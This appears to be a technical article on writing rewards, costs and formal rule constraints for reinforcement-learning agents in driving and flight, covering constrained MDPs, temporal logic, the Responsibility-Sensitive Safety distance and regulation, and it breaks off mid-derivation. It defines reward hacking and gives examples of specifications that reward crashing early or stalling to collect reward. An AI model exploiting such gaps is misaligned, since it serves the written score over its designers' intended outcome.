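# Specifying rewards and constraints for reinforcement learning in safety-critical tasks

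## What a reward function and a constraint tell a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and enters a new state. This cycle repeats, often millions of times in a simulator. The agent learns only from the score, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with the right answer. Anything the designers leave out of the score therefore has no influence on what the agent learns.

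Two example tasks illustrate the terms. In the first, a car must drive 10 km across a city to its destination, avoid collisions and obey traffic law. In the second, an aircraft must complete a manoeuvre that includes a steep dive. It must stay above a minimum altitude, keep within its structural load limits, avoid a stall (the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle) and keep clear of other traffic.

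For the car, the *state* includes its position and speed, the movements of nearby road users and the colour of the next traffic light. The *actions* are steering, throttle and brake. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, which might be a small positive number for progress along the route. One complete run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in that episode, often with later rewards discounted:

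$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ ranges from 0, where only the next reward counts, to 1, where a reward at the end of the trip counts as much as an immediate one.

An agent is trained to earn a high return, which can mean giving up reward in the short run. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves as a flying phone mast. Hovering over a dense crowd earns a high reward at every step, until the battery runs out and the mission fails. Leaving for the charger earns less at first but may earn more in total.

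The underlying mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the history. Real vehicles satisfy this only roughly. For example, a pedestrian hidden behind a van is part of the true state but doesn't appear in the car's camera images.

### Costs, thresholds and the constrained problem

A single reward has to combine many concerns into one number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what the score of a trip may need to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. When these are added together, a gain in one can offset a loss in another, so saving thirty seconds can make up for running a red light, depending on the weights.

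The alternative is to keep some of them out of the sum. A *cost* is a signal, kept apart from the reward, that records use or violation of a limit. It might be 1 for every red light the car runs, or the number of seconds the aircraft spends below its floor. A *threshold* is the largest amount of cost, or probability of violation, that a constraint allows. Put together, these make a *constrained Markov decision process*, a framework that usually goes back in citations to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the plainest version, for episodes of fixed length $H$:

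$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\right] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $d$ is the threshold, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average total cost stays within the threshold. A problem with several limits has a cost and a threshold for each. A threshold can also change during an episode; *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) mentions a speed limit that changes along the drive.

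Suppose the cost is 1 for each red light the agent runs, and the threshold $d$ is 0.01 per trip. A policy that runs one light in every hundred trips meets the constraint, and so does a policy that runs one in every thousand. The second policy gets no credit for running fewer lights, because policies that meet the constraint are ranked only by their return.

To solve such a problem, most algorithms fold the constraint back into a single expression. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

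$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big(J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected return and the expected total cost, both discounted. The number $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*: the weight on a cost that training raises while the constraint is violated and lowers while it is met. It looks like a penalty in the reward. The difference is that the designers choose $d$, which has a meaning in the world (red lights per trip), and training finds the weight.

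### Hard and soft limits, legal and physical limits

A *hard constraint* is a limit that the agent may not break for any gain in reward. A *soft constraint* is a limit that should normally hold but may give way to a more important one. Braking comfort is a good example of a soft constraint. In the British Highway Code, *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* calls early and light braking the safest way to slow down in normal circumstances, but tells drivers to brake immediately in an emergency.

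The literature does not use these two words consistently. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts constraints into three levels by strength of guarantee. At the strongest level, a limit holds at every time step; at the next, it holds with at least some stated probability; at the weakest, the method only encourages it, for example by adding a penalty for violations. The weakest level also includes limits on *average* total cost, as in the formula above. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead calls safety terms in the reward a soft constraint and presents the constrained process as the remedy. Both usages describe the mechanism, whereas the definitions above describe the priority of the limit, which the designers have to settle before they pick a mechanism.

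A hard constraint can be expressed simply in the constrained process by setting the threshold to zero. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if every episode has a cost of zero (leaving aside events of probability zero). *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a training algorithm of that name, argues for a zero threshold because any positive one "explicitly permits a certain level of unsafety". The threshold only defines the target, and a trained network may still miss it.

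Limits also differ in whether they come from the law or from physics. The general speed limit in built-up areas of England and Scotland is 30 mph, but a car is physically able to do 45 mph there. Braking distance is a physical limit, and no reward can shorten it at a given speed. The table in *Road Traffic Offence Information*, by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, gives braking distances of 14 m from 30 mph and 55 m from 60 mph, so a car going twice as fast needs about four times the distance.

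The speed limit therefore has to go into the reward or the constraints, because nothing else will make the agent obey it, while the braking limit has to go into the simulator. The 14 m figure implies a deceleration of about 6.4 m/s². If a simulator lets the car brake at 10 m/s², the agent learns that it can stop from 30 mph in 9 m, but on a real road it needs another 5 m. Jiang and colleagues also include in their vehicle model the fact that braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip, so a car braking as hard as it can is unable to swerve. The sideways force a tyre can deliver is at most $\sqrt{(\mu F_z)^2 - F_x^2}$, where $\mu$ is the grip of the road, $F_z$ is the load on the tyre and $F_x$ is the force already in use for braking or accelerating.

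The aircraft's load and stall limits come from physics, but the controls may well let the agent exceed them, which damages the airframe or makes the wing lose lift. These limits need a cost, as a speed limit does, and a faithful simulator.

Legal limits can be hard to turn into constraints. The Highway Code says the speed limit is an absolute maximum and that driving at that speed may be unsafe in some conditions. It also forbids crossing a solid white centre line on the driver's own side, but allows it where necessary to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A cost of 1 for every crossing would be stricter than the law, and could leave the car waiting behind a broken-down van until the van is moved.

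### States from which no action helps

At 30 mph with a pedestrian 10 m ahead, the car has hit nobody and is within the speed limit. But it needs 14 m to stop, so even if it brakes fully now, it will reach the pedestrian at about 16 mph. If there is no room to swerve, the car can no longer avoid the collision.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses nearly the same picture to define an *irrecoverable state*, which is not yet a violation but from which every possible sequence of actions eventually leads to one. Engineers can usually list the violations, such as contact with a person, but they usually cannot list the irrecoverable states, because that takes knowledge of how the vehicle moves. Thomas and colleagues therefore ask only for the list of violations, and assume that a violation follows an irrecoverable state within some fixed number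 of steps. For a car, the time needed to stop, about two seconds from 30 mph, bounds how far ahead the agent must look.

Delay enlarges the irrecoverable region. The official British stopping distance from 30 mph is 23 m, of which 9 m is the distance the car covers before the driver reacts. According to *stopping distances*, a page by the road-safety charity Brake, that figure assumes a reaction time of 0.67 seconds, whereas a review of the academic literature put the average at 1.5 seconds. At 1.5 seconds the car covers 20 m before the brakes bite and needs 34 m in all. A learned driver has delays of its own, in its sensors and its computation. The same arithmetic yields a safe gap behind a moving car. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses

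$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,T_r + \frac{v^2 - v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2a}$$

with $v$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ the speeds of the two cars, $T_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the strongest braking. At equal speeds only the reaction distance remains.

Irrecoverable states also occur in tests of driving models. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, on the path the vehicle actually took. At its logged speed, the car would have reached the object in half a second to two seconds, and in some samples even braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision. With half a second left, a car travelling faster than about 29 km/h cannot stop in time at that deceleration. Some of those cars could perhaps have steered around the object, so not all of these states are necessarily irrecoverable. In the rest, the driver's actions still matter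 because a slower impact does less harm, so the benchmark also measures contact speed. A cost of 1 per collision, whatever the speed, gives an agent in an irrecoverable state no reason to brake.

Jiang and colleagues also count a state as lost if there is some disturbance, such as a jolt from the road, that no combination of steering and braking could overcome. This makes the set of lost states larger, and it is the more prudent definition for a vehicle that will meet conditions its designers did not model.

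The aircraft can get into the same kind of trouble. The US Code of Federal Regulations section *Aerobatic flight* (1989) forbids aerobatics below 1,500 feet above the surface. Suppose the aircraft has a load limit of 4 g, four times its own weight, and is in a 60-degree dive at 70 m/s. If it pulls 4 g at constant speed, it loses about 250 feet before it levels out. Starting from 1,800 feet, it stays above the 1,500-foot floor. At 1,700 feet it is still 200 feet above the floor and has broken no rule, but it can no longer satisfy both limits. Pulling nearly 5 g would keep it above the floor but exceed the load limit.

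### What belongs to the specification

The *specification* is the reward, constraints, termination rules, discount factor and time step that together define the agent's task. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the written specification and what its designers or the law require. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the written reward while making the intended outcome worse.

The last three items on the list can change which policy is best, though they look like technical settings and are easy to copy from an earlier project. Termination rules are the clearest case. If the car loses 1 point per second, to encourage a quick trip, and the episode ends at a collision, then arriving after 20 minutes scores −1,200, while crashing after one minute scores −60. Unless some other term outweighs the difference, the best policy is to crash early.

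With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses half its weight every 69 steps, which is a little over a minute at one decision per second and seven seconds at ten per second. At ten decisions per second, the 20-minute trip has 12,000 steps, and a reward for arriving has a weight of less than $10^{-50}$ at the start. Discounting shrinks costs in the same way, so a collision in the fifteenth minute barely affects the total measured from the start of the trip. Knox and colleagues treat the return of a trip as undiscounted when they judge a reward function, and regard discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm. That seems right, but a designer who does discount should know how much weight the discount factor leaves on the end of the trip.

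The time step also sets how long each action lasts and how often the limits are checked. Driving models commonly output a planned position every half second. At 30 mph a car covers 6.7 m in that time, more than the length of most cars, so checking only at those moments can miss a collision. Theodoridis and colleagues fill in the path between the planned positions and check it 100 times per second.

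Published work has often left these settings out. In 2021, Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. They had to write to the authors about the other nine.

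## Turning laws and physical limits into measurable requirements

A cost signal needs a program that reads the positions and speeds of the vehicles and checks whether the agent has broken a limit. Few laws are precise enough for that. German drivers, for example, must normally keep far enough back to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly, but the rule gives no distance in metres.

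Designers turn such a sentence into a program by collecting the limits, stating the vehicle's operating conditions, defining the quantities to measure, writing each rule formally, adding the exceptions and running the result on recorded cases. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich worked out much of this method for road traffic and used every step to formalize the German following-distance rule.

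### Collecting the limits and choosing what to measure

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) began with the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. In their view, traffic laws are vague because courts have to be able to decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records the scene around it, so it can use a more exact rule. Before writing each rule as a formula, they restated it in exact everyday language so that lawyers could check it against the law.

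Their rules cover motorways with separate carriageways, no intersections and right-hand traffic. A sequel by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and assumes a clear view of the intersection. An agent trained only on those rules would receive no penalty for cutting off a cyclist, so the designers have to state the conditions the rules assume and keep the vehicle within them. New UN rules on automated driving make this a legal duty. According to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, manufacturers must first define the road types, speeds, weather and area for which they built the system, and it may be active only under those conditions.

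Each phrase in the restated rule then needs a *predicate*, a yes-or-no test on measured quantities. Another car is "in front" if its rear bumper is further along the lane than the agent's front bumper. Traffic is "congested" if at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. Braking is "abrupt" if it exceeds 2 m/s². Maierhofer and colleagues list these figures as user-defined parameters, so another team could choose different values for the same law.

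Physical limits need the same care. An aircraft's flight manual gives a stall speed for straight and level flight, say 30 m/s. In a 4 g pull-up the wing needs four times the lift, and lift grows with the square of the speed, so the stall speed doubles:

$$v_{\text{stall}}(n) = v_{\text{stall}}(1)\,\sqrt{n}$$

where $n$ is the load in multiples of the aircraft's weight. A cost that compares airspeed with the manual's 30 m/s would record nothing while the aircraft stalled at 55 m/s in the pull-up. The program has to measure speed and load together.

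### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Traffic rules are often about sequences of events, which ordinary logic handles awkwardly. *Temporal logic* adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used a version called linear temporal logic for dual carriageways. It can express that one event follows another but not how long anything lasts. Maierhofer and colleagues used metric temporal logic, in which each operator can carry a time interval. Their following-distance rule needs three operators:

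- $G(\varphi)$: the statement $\varphi$ holds at every moment from now on.
- $O_{[0,3]}(\varphi)$: $\varphi$ held at some moment in the past 3 seconds.
- $P(\varphi)$: $\varphi$ held at the previous moment.

A first attempt might be

$$G\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\big)$$

that is, whenever another vehicle is ahead in the agent's lane, the agent keeps a safe distance from it. But if another driver cuts in, the agent breaks this rule at once through no fault of its own. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore give it 3 seconds to restore the gap:

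$$G\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg\, O_{[0,3]}(\text{cut-in} \wedge P(\neg\,\text{cut-in})) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\big)$$

The expression inside $O$ is true only at the moment a cut-in starts, when it is happening now but was not happening a moment ago. The duty to keep the distance is suspended if a cut-in started within the past 3 seconds.

Other rules need longer lists of exceptions. On a German motorway, a car may not drive faster than the traffic to its left. The formal rule makes exceptions if the vehicle on the left is in a queue and the speed difference is under 20 km/h, if a broad lane marking separates the two vehicles, or if the car is on an access ramp and the main carriageway is flowing freely. Leaving out any of these exceptions makes the specification stricter than the law, like the cost for every crossing of a solid white line in the previous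 section.

The 3-second allowance also means that the agent cannot tell from current positions and speeds whether a short gap will incur a cost, because they do not show whether a cut-in began two seconds ago. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) solves this problem by turning each rule into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. At each time step, the automaton updates its state based on what just happened and emits a cost if the new state counts as a violation. The agent's observation includes the automaton's state. For the cut-in rule, the automaton would mostly be a timer. In nine of twelve simulated robot tasks, agents that observed the automaton's state ended training with fewer violations than agents that did not, and in the other three they ended with more.

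Translating a formula into code can also introduce errors. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, wrote traffic rules in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first stated the rules abstractly, then gave each vague term a concrete meaning, verified that step, and had Isabelle generate the monitoring code. This protects against programming mistakes, but not against misreading the law. Formal rules also make contradictions easier to find. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running several rules side by side as automata to see where they conflict, though deciding which rule should take priority is a separate task.

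### Measuring how far a rule is from being broken

A yes-or-no rule gives the agent no warning. A gap one centimetre too short counts as a violation, and a gap one centimetre longer counts as full compliance. The *robustness score* replaces the yes or no with a margin. For a predicate such as "the gap is at least the safe distance", the score is the gap minus the safe distance. Scores for longer formulas follow from four definitions:

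$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \min(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi))$$

$$\rho(\varphi \vee \psi) = \max(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)), \qquad \rho(G\varphi) = \min_t \rho(\varphi, t)$$

The score is positive when the agent satisfies the rule and negative when the agent breaks it. Suppose the gap differs from the safe distance by +5 m, +2 m, −3 m and +1 m at four successive checks. The score for "always keep a safe distance" is the minimum, −3 m, so the agent broke the rule and was 3 m too close at the worst moment.

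If one rule is in metres and another in metres per second, the minimum of their robustness scores depends on the choice of units, so designers have to scale each predicate first, for instance by dividing by a typical value. The score also keeps rising after the agent has met the rule. An agent rewarded for robustness therefore gains by leaving an 80 m gap where the law requires 40 m, whereas an agent under a constraint gains nothing from the extra distance.

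### Running the rules on recorded traffic

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. About 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance and 78% kept to the speed limits, but only 37% obeyed all the rules tested. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping and reversing, but no vehicle in the recordings stopped or reversed, so this result shows only that the formulas raise no false alarms.

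A pass rate of 63% could mean that many drivers follow too closely or that the formula is too strict. The first explanation is more likely, given the formula's parameters. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the following car and 10.5 m/s² for the car ahead. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the formula requires a gap of only about 7 m, which the following car covers in about a third of a second. It requires a larger gap when a fast car closes on a slow one, but it hardly seems strict at equal speeds. An agent trained to imitate these drivers would learn to break the rule.

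### The safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to quantify careful driving is Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out to formalise the *duty of care* in tort law, which obliges people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others. They point out that no driver can rule out every accident, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it. The model therefore aims for a car that never *causes* an accident, given stated assumptions about what other drivers may reasonably do. It formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can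 do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a formula for the following distance. The worst case begins when the lead car, travelling at $v_{\text{lead}}$, brakes as hard as the model allows, at $b_{\text{lead}}$. It stops after

$$\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}$$

The following car, at speed $v$, needs a response time $T_r$ before it reacts. In the worst case it is accelerating at $a$ during that time, so it covers $v\,T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} a\,T_r^2$ and reaches the speed $v + a\,T_r$. Then it brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$, the least braking it promises to apply, and needs another

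$$\frac{(v + a\,T_r)^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}}$$

The lead car brakes harder than the follower. Once the two speeds are equal, the lead car is the slower one from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. So the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end, and it is enough to check that some distance remains when both cars are at rest. The safe distance is the follower's total minus the lead car's stopping distance, or zero if that is negative:

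$$d_{\min} = v\,T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} a\,T_r^2 + \frac{(v + a\,T_r)^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}$$

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\text{own}}$ = 4 m/s², $b_{\text{lead}}$ = 8 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 seconds, the terms add up to $10 + 0.25 + 55.125 - 25 \approx 40.4$ m. With a response time of 1 second, they add up to $20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5$ m. The extra half second adds 10 m of travel at the original speed and about 6 m because the car accelerates for longer before it brakes.

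Because the gap between cars can shrink, the model adds a *proper response* to the safe distance. When the gap becomes too short, the following car may accelerate by no more than $a$ during the response time, and after that it must brake by at least $b_{\text{own}}$ until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for motion along the lane with a machine-checked proof. A cost function built on this model should therefore record a failure to brake rather than a short gap, which another driver may have caused.

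### How much depends on the assumed values

The proof holds for any positive values of the parameters as long as the lead car can brake harder than the follower, but the values the designers choose determine whether it protects anyone on a real road. The table starts from the 40.4 m example and changes one assumption at a time. The last row uses Maierhofer and colleagues' values at the same speeds.

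| Assumption | Required gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Original values, response time 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Response time 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Own braking 3 m/s² in place of 4 | 58.8 m |
| Lead car brakes at 10 m/s² in place of 8 | 45.4 m |
| Lead car stops instantly | 65.4 m |
| Values of Maierhofer and colleagues | 7 m |

If a lead car brakes at 10 m/s² and everything else goes as badly as the model allows, a follower 40.4 m behind would need about 5 m more to avoid a collision. A lead car that runs into a stationary lorry stops even faster. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, a car designed to allow for an instant stop would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They argue that regulators should set the model's values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may expect of one another.

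The value for own braking is the deceleration the car must be able to achieve with its brakes and tyres on the current road surface. On ice a car may manage only 1 m/s², so a value of 4 m/s² would be too high, and the designers need a separate value for each road condition.

The formula can also give too short a distance when the follower brakes harder than the lead car, because its derivation assumes the opposite. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 4 m/s², with the other values as in the first example, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the follower gains about 0.75 m on the lead car during the response time and another 1.1 m before the speeds match, so it needs nearly 2 m. The formula misses this because it accounts for the gap only at the start and the end, and here the gap is smallest while both cars are still moving.

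Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the model more as a way to break the goal of safety into conditions that a program can check than as a method of driving. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that its rules have no legal basis because they do not come from national law. The objection is fair. A car could follow all five rules while exceeding the speed limit, so the model cannot replace a formal version of the traffic code.

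### Rules for aircraft and ships

The same method works outside road traffic, and the difficulties are similar. The US ban on aerobatics below 1,500 feet, from the previous section, looks easy to formalise:

$$G\big(\text{aerobatic} \Rightarrow h \ge 1500 \text{ ft}\big)$$

The height $h$ is measured above the surface, so an altimeter that gives height above sea level is not enough without a terrain map. "Aerobatic" is harder to measure. The regulation defines aerobatic flight as an intentional manoeuvre involving an abrupt change of attitude, an abnormal attitude or abnormal acceleration, not necessary for normal flight. Designers could use the angles in a neighbouring US rule on parachutes, which applies to banks steeper than 60 degrees and climbs or dives steeper than 30 degrees, but they would still have to decide what "intentional" means for a neural network.

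At sea, the international collision regulations of 1972 cover two motor vessels on crossing courses. The vessel that has the other on its right-hand side must keep out of the way. With $F_{[0,T]}$ for "at some moment in the next $T$ seconds", a simple version is

$$G\big(\text{other vessel to the right} \wedge \text{risk of collision} \Rightarrow F_{[0,T]}(\text{gives way})\big)$$

A program can test for risk of collision by predicting how close the vessels will pass if neither turns. The regulations require action "in ample time" without giving a figure for $T$, and a sensible value would be far longer for a tanker than for a motorboat. The other vessel must hold its course and speed, but it may act once the first vessel is clearly failing to act, and it must act once the first vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. At that point the first vessel is in an irrecoverable state,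 so checking this condition requires a model of how both vessels turn.

### Training on rule robustness

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses robustness scores as the reward for following three German motorway rules: keeping a safe distance, not driving faster than traffic to the left, and a new rule that a car must be in the rightmost lane where a sign forbids overtaking. The last rule shows why learning might help. A conventional planner that looks 2 seconds ahead may begin to overtake a long lorry and detect the sign only when the car has no room to return to the right lane, which leaves the car in an irrecoverable state.

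Their system keeps the conventional planner, which proposes physically possible paths, and trains a network called a *critic* to predict the robustness the car will collect after each path. The planner then favours paths with high predicted robustness. They trained the critic on one rule at a time, using 100 highD scenarios, and added the no-overtaking signs by hand because the recordings contain none.

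They also found that, with robustness as the only reward, the predicted value of a state fell as the car approached its destination, because fewer steps remained in which to collect reward. A car that earns a positive score at every step can collect more by taking longer to arrive, so they added a reward for progress along the route.

There is little evidence that the method works. With a sign at 300 m, a direct check of the rule began to mark the left lane as bad at 250 m, while the critic did so about 20 m earlier, at about 230 m. At 25 m/s, that gives less than a second of extra warning. Huang and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the planner without learning, but they report only maps of predicted values and training curves, with no count of violations for either system. For the safe-distance rule, the critic learned to predict returns well, yet the average return fell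 from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there. Huang and colleagues suggest that early overfitting may be the cause.

### Rewarding compliance with the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, do count violations. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in a camera image and a text description and produces steering and throttle commands. They first trained it to imitate an automated expert in the driving simulator CARLA, then refined it by reinforcement learning on three checks based on the UK Highway Code:

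- **Speed.** The desired speed is the lowest of four limits, which depend on the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility.
- **Following distance.** The required gap is a base stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle.
- **Priority.** The car must slow down for pedestrians at a side road it is turning into and for people at several kinds of crossing.

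The second check uses the largest factor instead of multiplying the factors together, so a wet road in fog requires no more distance than the worse of the two conditions alone. The Highway Code does not specify how to combine the two conditions, so this rule is the designers' interpretation.

For each camera image, the training method samples four possible actions and projects the car's motion a short way ahead. It then scores each action on every rule that applies, giving +1 if the action satisfies the rule and −1 if not. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for each rule satisfied, minus the squared difference from the expert's action. Training then makes actions with above-average rewards more likely.

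On about 3,600 test images, the share of checks passed rose from 92.9% after imitation to 97.6% with the best of three training algorithms. Improvement varied widely between rules. After imitation alone, the policy never slowed down when it had to give way, but after reinforcement learning it always did. The share of icy-road cases in which it kept to a safe speed rose from 43.6% to 100%. Dagda and colleagues attribute the icy-road failures to the expert, whose own driving did not always comply. The following-distance score rose only from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, which they attribute to the right gap changing constantly with the behavior of other vehicles.

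They also retrained the policy with one rule removed from the reward at a time.

| Rules in the reward | Priority violations | Speed violations | Distance violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. The distance column fits that conclusion, and the speed column shows that the policy hardly needed the speed rule. The priority column does not fit, because priority violations rose to between 4.4% and 6.1% whichever rule was missing. Removing the speed rule increased them almost as much as removing the priority rule. Perhaps this is because all three rules reward slowing down, and the policy needed their combined effect. Whatever the reason, a designer who drops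 a rule that seems redundant should retest the others.

The percentages may also understate how often the car broke a rule when it applied. A following-distance score of 0.80 implies violations in about 10% of the images to which the rule applied, but the table lists 5.9%, which suggests that its rates are shares of a larger set of images. If people had priority in only a small part of that set, the 6.1% rate for failing to give way could mean that the car failed to do so most of the time.

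All of these results come from stored images, and the policy never drove a car. The same three formulas produced both the reward and the test score, so the test cannot reveal mistakes in them. A second network identifies what is in each image, and if it misses a pedestrian, the priority rule does not apply and the program records no violation. The best policy also braked in 38.7% of straight-driving cases, compared with about 30% for the other two algorithms. The reward gives no credit for finishing the trip, and only the pull towards the expert's actions discourages driving too slowly. The German motorway rules separately ban driving slowly enough to impede traffic, and a complete British rule set would need a similar rule.

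### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Regulators have mostly left manufacturers to set the numerical requirements. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that an automated vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that its manufacturer must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and road trials, then monitor the vehicles in service. Session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) describe the regulations as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety argument and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

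Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that it would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them objected, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News expected it to do so in about a month.

The standard of a "competent and careful" driver is as vague as "reasonable care". A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, with allowance for national differences. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or define the required behaviour directly, and the proposal does not rank one approach above the other. A manufacturer could therefore use a formula like the one from Responsibility-Sensitive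 Safety as part of its argument, but would have to justify the values used in it.

A regulation in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, acknowledges that systems that only assist a human driver may not be able to comply fully with traffic rules, because the rules are complex and differ between countries. It relies on the driver to make up for this. A fully automated car has no such driver, so its designers need a rule set for every country where it operates.

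Under certification practice for large aircraft, a system failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based their target for fatal accidents in automated driving partly on aviation standards. However, the aviation figure covers equipment failures, and a learned policy can choose a bad action even when all its equipment works.

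The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. In a constrained Markov decision process, that acceptable risk would be a constraint threshold above zero, but the Act does not specify its value.

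## Choosing between a penalty in the reward and a separate constraint

Once designers have a program that detects violations, they can either subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at each violation or record a separate cost and set a threshold for it. With a penalty, they choose how many points the car loses for running a red light, and the number of red lights it runs follows from training. With a constraint, they choose how many red lights the car may run, and training determines how many points it loses for each one.

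A penalty is easier to implement than a separate constraint, because any reinforcement-learning algorithm can handle it without changes. For a limit that the agent can always respect, the designers can calculate a sufficient penalty. For other limits, they may have to guess its size, which is the usual objection to penalties. If the designers later double the reward for progress, a penalty that used to be large enough may no longer keep the car from running red lights, whereas a threshold of one red-light violation per hundred trips still sets the same limit.

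### How large the penalty has to be

Thomas and colleagues derive the size of the penalty for a deterministic setting, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. After a violation, the agent stays in the violating state forever and receives $-C$ at every step. As before, an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps $H$.

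The derivation compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. At best, an agent that enters an irrecoverable state collects $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then pays $C$ forever:

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max} \;-\; \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,C$$

At worst, an agent that stays safe collects $r_{\min}$ forever, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action always wins if the first amount is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives

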